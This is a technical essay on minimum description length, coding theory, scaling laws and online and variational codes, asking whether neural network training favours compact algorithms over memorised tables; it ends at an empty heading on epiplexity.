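# Finite Capacity and Explicit Description-Length Penalties as Sources of Compression in Neural Networks

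## Code length, training loss and what makes an algorithm compact

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them until the function predicts the data well. Ordinary training tries to lower a score called the loss, which depends only on the predictions. Two networks with identical predictions therefore have identical losses, even if one computes its answers with a short general procedure and the other looks them up in an enormous list. Yet researchers who examine the inner workings of trained networks sometimes find short general procedures. Why would training produce a short solution if the loss does not depend on the solution's length?

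The question is easy to miss because people often describe the training of language models as compression. That description is correct in the sense that it refers to the length of the data, not the length of the model. Distinguishing the two requires a little coding theory.

### Bits, codes and cross-entropy

A bit is the information in one binary digit, which is enough to choose between two equally likely options. A code is a rule, agreed between a sender and a receiver, that gives every possible message its own string of binary digits. The description length of a message is the number of bits needed to send it using that code.

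Suppose no codeword may be the beginning of another, so that the receiver always knows where each one ends. The codeword 0 then uses up every string that starts with 0, which is half of all possible strings. In general, a codeword of length ℓ uses up a fraction 2^−ℓ of the strings, and these fractions cannot add up to more than 1. A model's probabilities also add up to 1, so the natural code gives an outcome of probability p a fraction p of the strings. Setting 2^−ℓ = p gives ℓ = −log2 p. If the probabilities are correct, no other code of this kind has a shorter average length.

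If 0 occurs with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2, encoding a 0 takes −log2 0.8 ≈ 0.32 bits and encoding a 1 takes −log2 0.2 ≈ 2.32 bits, for an average of about 0.72 bits per symbol. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives a sequence of 10,000 binary digits with roughly four times as many 0s as 1s. Encoding it with this model takes about 7,200 bits, compared with 10,000 for sending the digits as they are. A model with the two probabilities swapped would need about 19,200 bits.

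Arithmetic coding handles fractional code lengths, such as 0.32 bits for a symbol with probability 0.8, by encoding the whole message at once. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) describe it as the step-by-step narrowing of an interval that starts as 0 to 1. Each symbol selects a slice of the current interval in proportion to its probability. If A has probability 0.8 and B has 0.2, as in the worked example of *Language Models as Zero-shot Lossless Gradient Compressors* (2024), the message AAB narrows the interval to 0–0.8, then 0–0.64, then 0.512–0.64. The final width is 0.128, the product of the three probabilities, so the ideal code length is −log2 0.128 ≈ 2.97 bits. The sender transmits enough binary digits to specify a range inside the final interval. The digits 1001 are enough, since they specify the range 0.5625 to 0.625. This uses four digits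 instead of the ideal 2.97, but the rounding happens only once per message, so it is negligible over a long text.

A language model assigns a probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, so adding up their negative logarithms gives the length of the text in code:

L(D|H) = −Σ log2 p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

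Here D is the data and H the model. The sum is also the cross-entropy loss, the standard training objective, except that training software normally uses natural logarithms and reports the loss in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The summed loss, converted to bits, is therefore the length of the message needed to send the data to a receiver who already has the model. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) prove that a predictor whose expected loss is δ bits above the unavoidable minimum gives a compressor within δ + 2 bits of that minimum, and that a compressor within δ bits gives a predictor within δ bits. Their compressors must be order-preserving, meaning that codewords sort in the same order as the messages. Without that condition, the step from compressor to predictor can fail badly if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute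 and hard to invert, and cryptographers widely believe they exist.

Delétang and colleagues have good grounds for calling the ordinary training loss a "maximum-compression objective". They found that Chinchilla, a language model trained mostly on text, could compress patches of photographs to 43.4% of their raw size, against 58.5% for the image format PNG. The 43.4% excludes the size of Chinchilla itself, although a receiver would need its weights to decode the patches. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes that, strictly, the bits for the parameters should count too. They are included in a two-part code, which sends the model first and then the data encoded using the model. The training loss measures only the length of the second part.

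### Three things a network might compress

Compression can apply to the data, the network's activations or its weights. The activations are the intermediate values the network computes for a particular input, and research on the "information bottleneck" studies how far they discard the details of the input while keeping whatever predicts the output. The question above is about the weights, because a list or a learned procedure has to be stored in them.

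A network can succeed at one kind of compression without succeeding at others. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) notes that image classifiers can reach 100% training accuracy on randomly assigned labels. Given the weights, describing those labels takes almost no bits, but because the labels follow no rule, the information has only moved into the weights. Engineers can also prune a trained network or round its weights to fit it on a phone, but this redundancy in the stored numbers is not evidence that training preferred a short solution.

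### What training does to the weights

Gradient descent, the standard training method, computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves each weight a small step downhill:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

where w stands for the weights and η for the step size. In practice each step uses a small batch of data. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch, and in single-epoch training the network meets each item once. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla roughly this way on 1.4 trillion tokens. Only roughly, because the mixture of sources was uneven: the run went through its Wikipedia text 3.4 times and its main collection of web pages 1.24 times, but through only 13% of its computer code. Where text really is new, the loss on each batch is an unbiased estimate of the loss on unseen text.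 With many epochs the training loss can keep falling just because the network has stored the examples.

Many training runs add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

w ← (1 − ηγ)w − η∇L(w)

For plain gradient descent, weight decay is the same as adding a penalty of (γ/2)Σw² to the loss. The penalty depends on the size of the weights, not on the number of bits needed to store them. Weights of 3 and 0.3 each take up 16 bits in memory, but the penalty on the first is a hundred times larger.

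### Tables, heuristics and compact algorithms

Weights can produce correct answers in at least three ways. A memorized table stores the answer to each training case separately. A heuristic is a rule that works on a limited set of cases, and a network may hold many of them. A compact algorithm is a general rule whose description is much shorter than a list of the cases it covers.

Multiplication shows how far apart the sizes can be. A table of all products of two numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries of up to 20 bits, or 20 million bits in all. Leaving out duplicates such as 7 × 12 and 12 × 7 halves that. For numbers of up to six digits the table grows to a trillion entries of 40 bits each. Long multiplication needs only the products of single digits, 100 entries of 7 bits, plus instructions for shifting, carrying and adding, which fit in a few lines of code. The same instructions then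 serve for numbers of any length. (Compactness depends on the cases, though. For someone who only ever multiplies single digits the 700-bit table is the whole job, and the instructions are dead weight.)

Grünwald makes the same point with programs. A one-line program can print a 10,000-digit sequence that repeats 0001, but the shortest program that prints the results of 10,000 coin tosses will almost certainly be about as long as the sequence. The length of the shortest program that prints a sequence is called its Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant that is the same for every sequence, but no algorithm can compute the length in general. Researchers who want to measure how compact a network's solution is must therefore choose a particular code. The length under that code is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest description,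 since a shorter one may exist.

Heuristics are less familiar than the other two. For example, three rules can together find 47 × 63, though none of them does the full multiplication. The first uses only the last digits, 7 and 3, to show that the product ends in 1. The second uses the fact that 63 is a multiple of 9, so the product must be too. The third estimates that the product is between 2,900 and 3,050. The only number that satisfies all three is 2,961, which is the correct product.

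Something like this seems to happen in real language models. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models (two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They swapped in internal values from other prompts, one component at a time, to see which components changed the answer. In the smaller Llama model, the components they identified accounted for 96% of task performance, and about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough in the later layers. One of those neurons responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the probability of answers in that range. It fires for 226 − 68, as do several unrelated neurons, and each raises the probability of 158. The researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons into heuristic types like this one, and concluded that the models use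 neither a robust algorithm nor memorization.

That conclusion is probably somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. The categories came from inspecting activation patterns by eye, and a neuron that matches a simple pattern could still be part of a more orderly computation. The prompts were also limited to those the models already answered correctly. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing such neurons severely impaired arithmetic but left many other abilities comparatively intact. This confirms that the neurons matter, but not how they work together. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds digit-by-digit processing, cites a rival proposal in which models add by rotating around a circle (the "Clock" algorithm), and treats the question as open. Still, the middle category is a real possibility, since a network can stop relying on a lookup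 table without having learned the general rule.

### The scaling law

How much does the size of a network matter to its loss? Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the results with one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

In this formula, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which should correspond to the entropy of the text, the part no model could predict. The approximation term, A/N^α, is how far even a perfectly trained network of N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. The data term, B/D^β, is the shortfall from taking a finite number of training steps on a finite sample.

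The 2022 constants have since been superseded. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 data points off a published plot, repeated the fit and got different numbers. Part of the discrepancy came from rounding, because the original paper printed 0.28 for an exponent nearer 0.285. The rest came from an optimizer that had stopped too early, as the original authors confirmed. The last three rows below show what each set of constants implies for Chinchilla's size and data, in nats per token.

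| | Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| Approximation term | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The correction moves loss from the data term to the irreducible term and barely changes the approximation term, which depends on network size. The recommended number of training tokens per parameter, calculated from the fitted constants, also falls from about 70 to about 20, which is the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

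There was also some confusion about N. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) notes that the 2022 law counts all parameters, whereas an earlier law left out the embeddings, the part of the network that turns tokens into vectors. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the reported counts differed by up to 15.2% from those given by a standard formula for the same architectures. They refitted the law under three interpretations of N, and neither the constants nor the ratio of about 20 changed meaningfully.

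A more basic objection is that the formula fits poorly compared with an ordinary neural-network regression and has no theoretical basis (*On the origin of neural scaling laws*, 2026). Hoffmann and colleagues gave a rough argument for its shape, but the theory they used suggested exponents near one half, and their fitted values were well below that. It seems safest to treat the law as a summary of the range people have measured.

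Within that range, A/N^α shrinks as networks grow but never reaches zero, so a network of any given size leaves some predictable structure unlearned. The term does not measure storage alone, since a larger network can also carry out longer computations. The formula also does not distinguish a network full of tables from one full of rules.

### Two possible sources of compression

A capacity limit could produce compression because weights that cannot store everything useful have room only for what lowers the loss most in the space available. A rule takes less space than the cases it covers. A penalty on each stored bit could also produce compression. If the objective adds λ times the code length of the parameters to the code length of the data, each bit stored in the parameters raises the total unless it shortens the data's code by at least λ bits.

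Ordinary training always has a capacity limit but no explicit penalty on description length. The limit may not constrain what a network learns, however. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* that when model and data grow together in the compute-optimal proportion, the information a network absorbs grows more slowly than its capacity.

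## The parameter cost in a two-part code

Charging a network for the contents of its weights requires a way to count the bits in them. The standard way comes from the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Suppose a sender has a set of pictures and their labels, and a receiver has only the pictures. The two have agreed on a network architecture. The sender trains the network, transmits its weights, and then transmits the labels using the code that the network's predictions define. The whole message takes

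L(H) + L(D|H)

bits. L(H) is the parameter cost, the bits spent on stating the model. L(D|H) is the data cost, which is the summed loss in bits. The MDL principle is to choose the H with the smallest total.

Grünwald illustrates the trade-off with polynomials fitted to scattered points. A straight line has only two coefficients to send, but it misses most of the points, so the sender needs many bits to correct its errors. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are points can pass through all of them, but its coefficients take up most of the message. The shortest message usually comes from a polynomial of intermediate degree.

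A more general objective is λL(H) + L(D|H), where λ weights the description length of the hypothesis. Setting λ = 1 minimizes the total message length but does not necessarily give the best predictions. For binary classifiers, *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (2025) gives the worst long-run error for each λ at a given level of label noise.

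### A code for models is a prior over models

The model's probabilities already determine the code for the data, but the parameter cost depends on which models we choose to give short codewords.

Kraft's inequality, the constraint on codewords from the previous section, applies to models as well as data. The fractions 2^−L(H) cannot sum to more than 1 over all models, so they behave like probabilities. A code for models amounts to a prior, a probability assigned to each model before anyone sees the data. Conversely, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) sets out, any distribution P gives valid code lengths of −log2 P, rounded up to whole bits. Minimizing L(H) + L(D|H) is therefore the same as maximizing P(H) × P(D|H), which gives the maximum a posteriori model in Bayesian statistics.

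Take nine possible coins whose chances of landing heads are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Giving each the same length costs log2 9 ≈ 3.2 bits. Another code could spend 1 bit on the fair coin and 4 bits on each of the others, since 1/2 + 8 × 1/16 = 1. This is a prior that gives the fair coin a probability of one half. A biased coin then has to shorten the data's code by more than 3 bits to be worth naming. Shortening the fair coin's codeword further would mean lengthening at least one of the others. (None of this requires anyone to believe that fair coins are common. Grünwald treats the preference for simple models as a strategy for learning from limited data, which can work well even when the world is complicated.)

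For network weights, a common choice is a Gaussian prior centred on zero. If the sender states every weight to the same precision, the code length of a weight w is a constant plus w²/(2σ²) nats, where σ is the prior's standard deviation. With σ = 1, a weight of 3 takes about 6.5 more bits to encode than a weight of zero, and a weight of 0.3 takes 0.06 more bits. Weight decay uses the same squared penalty. But this code doesn't account for how precisely each weight needs to be stated, which Hinton and van Camp called "a terrible waste of bits" in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*.

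### The price of a real-valued weight

An exact real number has infinitely many digits, so the sender must round the weight and decide how coarsely to do so. Coarser rounding saves bits on the weight but makes the predictions worse.

Let ŵ be the value that fits n data items best. The data cost has no slope at ŵ, so close by it rises with the square of the distance:

data cost at w ≈ data cost at ŵ + (nc/2)(w − ŵ)²

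Here c is the curvature of the loss per item, and the costs are in nats. Suppose the sender rounds to the nearest point on a grid with spacing δ. The rounding error can be anything between −δ/2 and δ/2, and its mean square is δ²/12, so rounding adds ncδ²/24 nats to the data cost on average. If the weight lies somewhere in a range of width R, there are R/δ grid points, and naming one takes ln(R/δ) nats. The total to minimize is

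ln(R/δ) + ncδ²/24

Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives δ = √(12/(nc)). The best spacing shrinks as 1/√n, so naming a grid point takes (1/2) log2 n bits plus a constant that depends on R and c. Rounding adds only half a nat, about 0.7 bits, however large n is. With four times as much data, the best grid is twice as fine and each weight takes one more bit.

For the sequence of 10,000 digits with a fifth of them 1s, the model has a single parameter, the probability of a 1, with R = 1 and c = 1/(0.2 × 0.8) = 6.25. The best spacing is about 0.014, which gives 72 possible values and a parameter cost of 6.2 bits. Stating the exact number of 1s would take log2 10,001 ≈ 13.3 bits, roughly twice as many, and would reduce the data cost by less than one bit. A spacing that is too coarse is worse. If the only available values were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, naming one would take just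 2.3 bits, but using 0.3 in place of 0.2 would add about 370 bits to the data cost.

In a regular model with k weights, the same calculation applies in k directions, for a parameter cost of about

(k/2) log2 n

plus a term that does not grow with n. With k = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, each weight costs (1/2) log2 1,000,000 ≈ 10 bits and the whole model about 10,000. Sending the weights as ordinary 32-bit numbers would take 32,000. Spread over a million items, the parameter cost is only a hundredth of a bit per item, and an extra weight pays for itself if it saves 10 bits over the entire dataset. The charge on a weight grows very slowly with n, while the savings from a real regularity grow in proportion to n. This is why MDL tends to select larger models as data accumulates.

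Many models are not regular, however. Grünwald's conditions for regularity include a best-fitting point away from the edge of the parameter range, and he warns that the approximation generally holds only if k is much smaller than n. A network with three hidden layers of 200 units has about 240,000 weights when built for MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 labelled pictures of handwritten digits. The formula gives 1.9 million bits for the parameters, whereas sending the 60,000 labels with no model takes 199,000. Practical codes also exceeded 199,000 bits. Blier and Ollivier put the weights alone at over 400,000 bits for MNIST networks that others had pruned and rounded to save space. If these were the best available codes, not training the network would be the better choice under MDL.

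### What the training loss leaves out

Gradient descent on the two-part objective would follow the slope of L(H) + L(D|H), while ordinary training follows the slope of L(D|H) alone. If weight settings A and B make identical predictions, their two-part totals differ by exactly L(A) − L(B), which the training loss omits. If A and B are connected by a path of settings that all make the same predictions, the loss is constant along it, so the loss gradient doesn't push the weights toward the end with the shorter description. Any such push has to come from something else, such as weight decay or the noise in the training steps.

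For the multiplication table from the previous section, the missing term is large. Each answer takes up to 20 bits. Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that the general procedure takes 2,000 bits. The sender has three ways to transmit n different answers:

| | Parameter cost | Data cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 20n | 20n |
| Memorized table | 20n | 0 | 20n |
| General procedure | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

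The training loss measures only the middle column, which is the same for the table and the procedure. The procedure gives the shortest total message once there are more than 100 answers. With fewer than 100, the shortest message uses no model, even though a correct rule exists.

If each question appears only once, the table can't shorten the total code, because each bit stored in the weights saves only one bit of data. If each question appears five times, sending the answers separately takes 100n bits, while the table still takes 20n. So when each stored bit adds one bit to the code length, memorizing a fact shortens the total code only if the fact recurs in the data.

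### Noisy weights and the bits-back argument

Rounding makes a poor training objective. The code length of a rounded weight jumps from one grid point to the next, so it has no useful slope for gradient descent to follow. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp replaced the rounding with noise. Instead of a single value, each weight has a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and standard deviation, and training adjusts both. Let P be the prior that sender and receiver agree on and Q the distribution that training arrives at. The objective is

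KL(Q‖P) + average of L(D|w) over weights w drawn from Q

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the parameter cost. It is the average of log2(Q(w)/P(w)) when w is drawn from Q. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight that training has narrowed to 0.5 ± 0.01 adds 6.1 bits, and one at 0.5 ± 0.5 adds about 0.6 bits. A weight whose distribution is the same as the prior adds no bits and carries no information about the data.

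Adding more noise to a weight reduces the number of bits needed to encode it but makes the predictions worse. The best standard deviation is about 1/√(nc), so it shrinks with n as the grid spacing did, and a weight that affects the predictions again takes roughly (1/2) log2 n bits. The advantage is that each weight now has its own code length, so a weight with no effect on the predictions can return to the prior and take no bits.

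Bits-back coding lets a sender transmit a noisy weight in few bits, even though the sender must transmit a definite value. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the method to a 1990 scheme by Wallace. The sender has some unrelated random bits to transmit as well, perhaps part of another file, and uses them to pick a definite value w from Q. Sending w with the prior's code takes −log2 P(w) bits, plus a term for the precision. The sender then transmits the labels, encoded with w. Once the receiver has decoded everything, they have the same data as the sender, so they can run the same learning algorithm, arrive at the same Q, and work out which random bits led to w. This recovers −log2 Q(w) of the random bits, plus the same precision term, which cancels. The net length for the weight is log2(Q(w)/P(w)) bits, and its average is the divergence.

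If a weight has 16 equally likely values, specifying one takes 4 bits. If any of 4 neighbouring values would work equally well, the choice among them can encode 2 bits of the other file, so the weight itself adds only 2 bits to the total. Nobody needs to send such a message in practice. The argument only shows that the divergence is a real code length. The divergence is also differentiable, so gradient descent can reduce it.

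Hinton and van Camp tested the method on one very small dataset, predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements of each. They trained a network with 521 weights on 105 molecules. On 420 other molecules, its squared error was 0.286 times that of always guessing the average. The corresponding figure was 0.967 with no penalty on the weights and 0.317 with carefully tuned weight decay, so the method was only slightly better than weight decay.

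When they counted the weights' description length in full from the start, the network quickly settled on weights that contained almost no information and predicted the average for every molecule. To avoid this, they multiplied that length by 0.05 at first and raised the multiplier to 1 in stages. Even then, the network that always predicted the average had the lowest total description length they found. They called this result "a serious embarrassment" for either the MDL principle or their way of describing the weights. The problem seems more likely to lie in how they described the weights. The data did contain a regularity, since another network could make predictions for molecules it had never seen, but their code needed too many bits to describe it.

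Their exact calculation worked only for networks with one nonlinear hidden layer and linear outputs. Graves (2011), in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, replaced it with a sampling method that works for most architectures.

### Training on random labels

In 2018, Blier and Ollivier used this variational objective to test how a parameter cost affects memorization. They trained the MNIST network with three hidden layers of 200 units once with the true labels and once with random ones. The benchmark was the 199,000 bits needed to send 60,000 labels without a model, at log2 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per label.

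They report that ordinary stochastic gradient descent can fit the random labels, although their plot shows only the variational runs. When the objective included the parameter cost, the total on true labels fell below the benchmark, and about half of it was information in the weights. On random labels, the total settled at the benchmark and the divergence went to zero, so the network had stored nothing about the labels and assigned equal probability to all ten digits.

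This result matches the break-even argument, since storing a random label saves 3.3 bits of data but adds at least 3.3 bits of parameters. Blier and Ollivier also prove that no code could do appreciably better, because any method has less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than 21 bits on a set of random labels. The network in the experiment is tiny by current standards, but the bound does not depend on the network.

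The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the penalty, because variational training also adds noise to the weights, and either could interfere with memorizing. This kind of training can also get stuck at zero information even when there is something to learn, as the useless network of 1993 showed. That is less of a concern here because the same setup did learn from true labels. The paper's introduction goes too far in stating that "no information is present in the model parameters" of networks that reach 100% training accuracy on random labels. That description fits the variational run, but not ordinary networks that have stored the labels in their weights.

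The experiment also gives the network no rule to find, so it tests only whether the penalty discourages memorization, not whether it would lead a network to a compact algorithm when one exists. Later experiments examine that question by training networks on formal languages with an explicit penalty.

On real labels, the variational code used more bits than necessary. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the shortest variational message took 89,000 bits, against 166,000 with no model. The network that produced it was small and classified under 70% of test images correctly (the paper gives both 61.6% and 66.5%), while ordinary training of a larger network reached about 93%. An online code, which never sends the weights, produced a much shorter message for the same labels. The labels were therefore more compressible than the variational code suggested, and part of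 the variational message's length came from the code's own inefficiency.

### Does the cost depend on the language?

All of these numbers depend on the choice of code. For example, a programming language with built-in multiplication needs one symbol for a procedure that takes many lines in a language without it. An old complaint about MDL is that anyone can make a complicated model look simple by giving it a short codeword.

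The sender and receiver must fix the code before seeing the data. Otherwise the sender could let the single digit 1 stand for the entire dataset. Grünwald shows that the code must not change with the amount of data either. If it could, then for each n its codewords could all be reserved for models that spell out a sequence of n symbols, and the shortest description would always be a memorized one. With a fixed code and enough data, two-part MDL selects the model that generated the data for many families of models, provided that the code gives that model a finite length. The amount of data needed depends on the code and could be far more than anyone has.

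Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, prove a stronger guarantee for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They show that two-part codes exist for transformers whose shortest message, as the network's time and memory grow, comes within a constant of the shortest that any two-part code can achieve. The constant is the same for every dataset. Their proof sets the weights so that the transformer acts as an interpreter for a program written in its learned prompt, which makes the parameter cost the length of that program.

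In practice, the constant may be larger than any quantity a researcher wants to measure. The codes people use are also much less flexible. If two layers contain the same block of weights, a code that encodes each weight separately describes the block twice, even though an instruction to repeat it would be short. A long parameter description may therefore mean only that the code cannot express the pattern in the weights.

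A better code also does not guarantee a better network. An explicit penalty changes which solution has the lowest score, but training may not find that solution. Shaw and colleagues built a compact solution to an algorithmic task by hand and confirmed that their objective favoured it, but standard optimizers starting from random weights did not find it.

### Many weight settings for one function

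The classical formula also assumes that a single weight setting fits the data best. Grünwald states this assumption explicitly, and it is reasonable for a coin or a polynomial but badly wrong for neural networks.

Reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's function. A layer of 200 units has 200! orderings, so a message that specifies one of them uses about 1,245 bits that the receiver doesn't need. Bits-back coding could recover those bits if Q covered all the orderings, but a separate Gaussian for each weight usually covers only one. This correction is small compared with the 1.9 million bits that the formula gives for the MNIST network.

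Weights that have no effect on the predictions make a larger difference to the parameter code length. Suppose a unit in the first layer of that network has outgoing weights of zero. Its 784 incoming weights and its bias can then take any values without changing the predictions. The curvature c is zero in all 785 directions, so the best grid spacing √(12/(nc)) is infinite and these parameters need no bits. Yet (k/2) log2 n still assigns them about 6,200 bits. In such models k/2 is too large a coefficient for log2 n, and a smaller number, the local learning coefficient, replaces it.

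## What a single pass over the data charges

A sender can use a neural network to encode a dataset without sending the network's weights. In an online, or prequential, code, the sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and train them in step. They agree beforehand on the architecture, the initial weights, the training procedure and a seed for any random choices. The sender encodes the first item with the probabilities of the untrained network. The receiver decodes it, and both take the same training step on it. The sender then encodes the second item with the updated network, and they repeat this process until the end of the dataset. By then the receiver has all the data and the trained weights, because the receiver's network has gone through the same training steps.

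If w_i stands for the weights after i items, the message has length

L_online = −Σ log2 p(x_i | w_{i−1})

Each term in the code length is the loss on an item the network has not yet trained on. Single-epoch training already computes these losses, one batch at a time, before each update. Adding them up and converting to bits therefore gives the length of a valid code for the data, apart from the small fixed length of the training program. The code is valid because the sender encodes each item before training on it. In a second epoch, the receiver already has every item, so the losses no longer measure the length of anything the sender needs to send.

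The weights still add to the length of the code, as the earlier sequence of 10,000 digits, a fifth of them 1s, shows. Suppose the predictor gives the next digit a probability of (1s so far + 1)/(digits so far + 2) of being a 1. The first digit takes 1 bit. If it is a 0, a second 0 takes 0.58 bits and a third takes 0.42. The whole sequence takes 7,225.9 bits, whatever the order of the digits. A receiver who knew the right proportion from the start would need 7,219.3 bits. The difference of 6.6 bits is close to what the two-part code used for its single parameter, which was 6.2 bits plus about 0.7 for rounding. In the online code, the extra bits come from poor early predictions.

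The extra length, compared with encoding the same data using the final model, is the regret of the online code.

### Online and variational codes on MNIST

For neural networks, an online code can be far shorter than a code that describes the weights. Blier and Ollivier sent the 60,000 MNIST labels in blocks. They encoded the first block with equal probabilities for all ten digits, trained a network on it, used that network to encode the next block, then retrained on everything sent so far. (This is not a single pass, since each retraining can go over the old labels many times. The code is still valid, because the receiver has those labels too.)

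The paper's best online message took 4,100 bits, or about 0.07 bits per label, and the final network classified 99.5% of test images correctly. The best variational message took 22,200 bits according to the paper's table and 24,100 according to its text, so the online message was five to six times shorter. On CIFAR-10, the online message took 45,300 bits, about half the length of the variational one.

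Blier and Ollivier chose the best network for each code separately, so they were not comparing two codes for the same network. The variational code did best with small networks. Even so, the wide gap was surprising, because for regular models Bayesian and online codes have about the same overhead as a two-part code, (k/2) log2 n bits. Deep networks are not regular, and the cause of the gap is still unknown. The variational training may have found poor solutions, or independent Gaussian noise on each weight may be too crude a description of what the data determine about the weights.

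### The area above the final loss

A receiver of the online message ends up with both the data and the model. The number of bits in the model should therefore be the length of the message minus the bits needed to encode the data once the model is known. On a plot of the loss during training, this difference is the area between the curve and its final level. The area is zero if the loss never falls, as with random data, and small if the loss drops at once and then stays flat, as with a trivial pattern. It is large only if the loss keeps improving over a long stretch of training.

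The scaling law from the first section gives a rough figure for a large language model. What follows is arithmetic from the fitted law, not a measurement. The irreducible loss E and the approximation term A/N^α stay constant during a run, so they cancel, which leaves

regret ≈ ∫ (B/x^β − B/D^β) dx = B·D^(1−β)·β/(1−β) nats

with x running from 0 to D. Finzi and colleagues derive the same growth rate, although their printed formula leaves out the constant B. For Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and 70 billion parameters:

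| | Constants of Hoffmann and colleagues | Constants of Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Regret in nats | 8.9 × 10^10 | 6.1 × 10^10 |
| Regret in bits | 1.28 × 10^11 | 8.8 × 10^10 |
| Bits per parameter | 1.8 | 1.25 |
| Share of the whole online message | 3% | 2% |

The calculation treats the law as the loss curve of a single run, but Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to the final losses of separate runs, each with its own schedule for reducing the step size. Partway through a long run the steps are still large and the loss is usually higher than at the end of a shorter run, so a real curve probably encloses more area. The calculation also assumes that every token is new, which was only roughly true of Chinchilla, and that the power law holds from the first token, which is clearly false. The law predicts a loss of hundreds of nats at the start, when guessing evenly among 50,000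 tokens would give less than 11. This error has little effect because the first million tokens contribute less than a thousandth of the total.

A more serious problem is that the formula no longer depends on N. A network of 5 billion parameters trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens would have the same regret, which comes to 26 bits per parameter with the older constants and 18 with the newer ones. Software commonly stores each parameter in 16 bits, so for small networks with long training runs, the regret must overstate what the weights contain. One likely reason is that a network can learn something early, benefit from it for a while and later overwrite it, and the regret still includes the bits it overwrote.

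The regret's growth rate may be more reliable than its level. With the newer constants, the regret grows as D^0.63, so doubling the data multiplies it by about 1.55. If the network also doubles in size, the information per parameter falls.

Finzi and colleagues checked this on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They chose checkpoints with about 20 training tokens per parameter and measured the area under the loss curves. The regret grew sublinearly with the number of parameters N, roughly as N^0.5, with an uncertainty of 0.1 in the exponent. They compared it with a simpler bound of 4 bits per parameter, based on the fact that rounding parameters to 4 bits does little damage to the predictions. The simpler bound was lower at every size in the Pythia range. They estimate that the regret bound would become lower at about 20 billion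 parameters in the text and 30 billion in a caption. Setting their fitted curve equal to 4 bits per parameter gives about 22 billion.

The subtraction also has a logical gap, because the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound itself. The online code length is an upper bound on the shortest joint description of data and model, and the final loss is an upper bound on the shortest description of the data given the model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* acknowledges this gap and treats the area as a heuristic.

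### A code for the model alone

Almost all of the online message encodes details of the text that no model could predict. A receiver doesn't need that particular text to reproduce a similar network, because any other sample from the same distribution should work about as well. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) use this in *Requential Coding* to build a valid code for a model without its data.

The sender and receiver each have a "student" network, and the sender also has a "teacher", usually an ordinary network being trained on real data. At each step, a shared random seed lets both sides generate the same list of candidate batches from the student's predictions. The sender picks one using a rule that makes the chosen batches follow the teacher's distribution, and transmits only that batch's position in the list. Both sides then train the student on that batch.

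If the teacher and student both give heads and tails equal probability, the sender can use the first candidate, and the message is nearly empty. An online code would use 1 bit for every toss. If the teacher gives probability 1 to an answer to which the student gives 1/8, the sender will need about eight candidates, and encoding the position of the chosen one takes about 3 bits. In general, the number of bits needed at each step is roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the student from the teacher, so the message encodes only the information the teacher adds.

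For compute-optimal language models, the code length was about 1 bit per parameter, and this ratio declined with model size when the smallest models were excluded. This result, obtained with a proper code, supports the trend that Finzi and colleagues had extrapolated from the heuristic. At equal loss, larger networks also had shorter codes than smaller ones, even over a hundredfold increase in parameters, whereas counting parameters would rank them in the opposite order.

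The code describes the student, which only approximates the teacher. The code never gets shorter during training, so it too includes information that the student has since lost. It is more useful for measuring description length than for storing the student, because the time needed to search for a suitable candidate grows exponentially with the divergence. Qiu and colleagues therefore calculated the code length without carrying out the search.

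### Epiplexity

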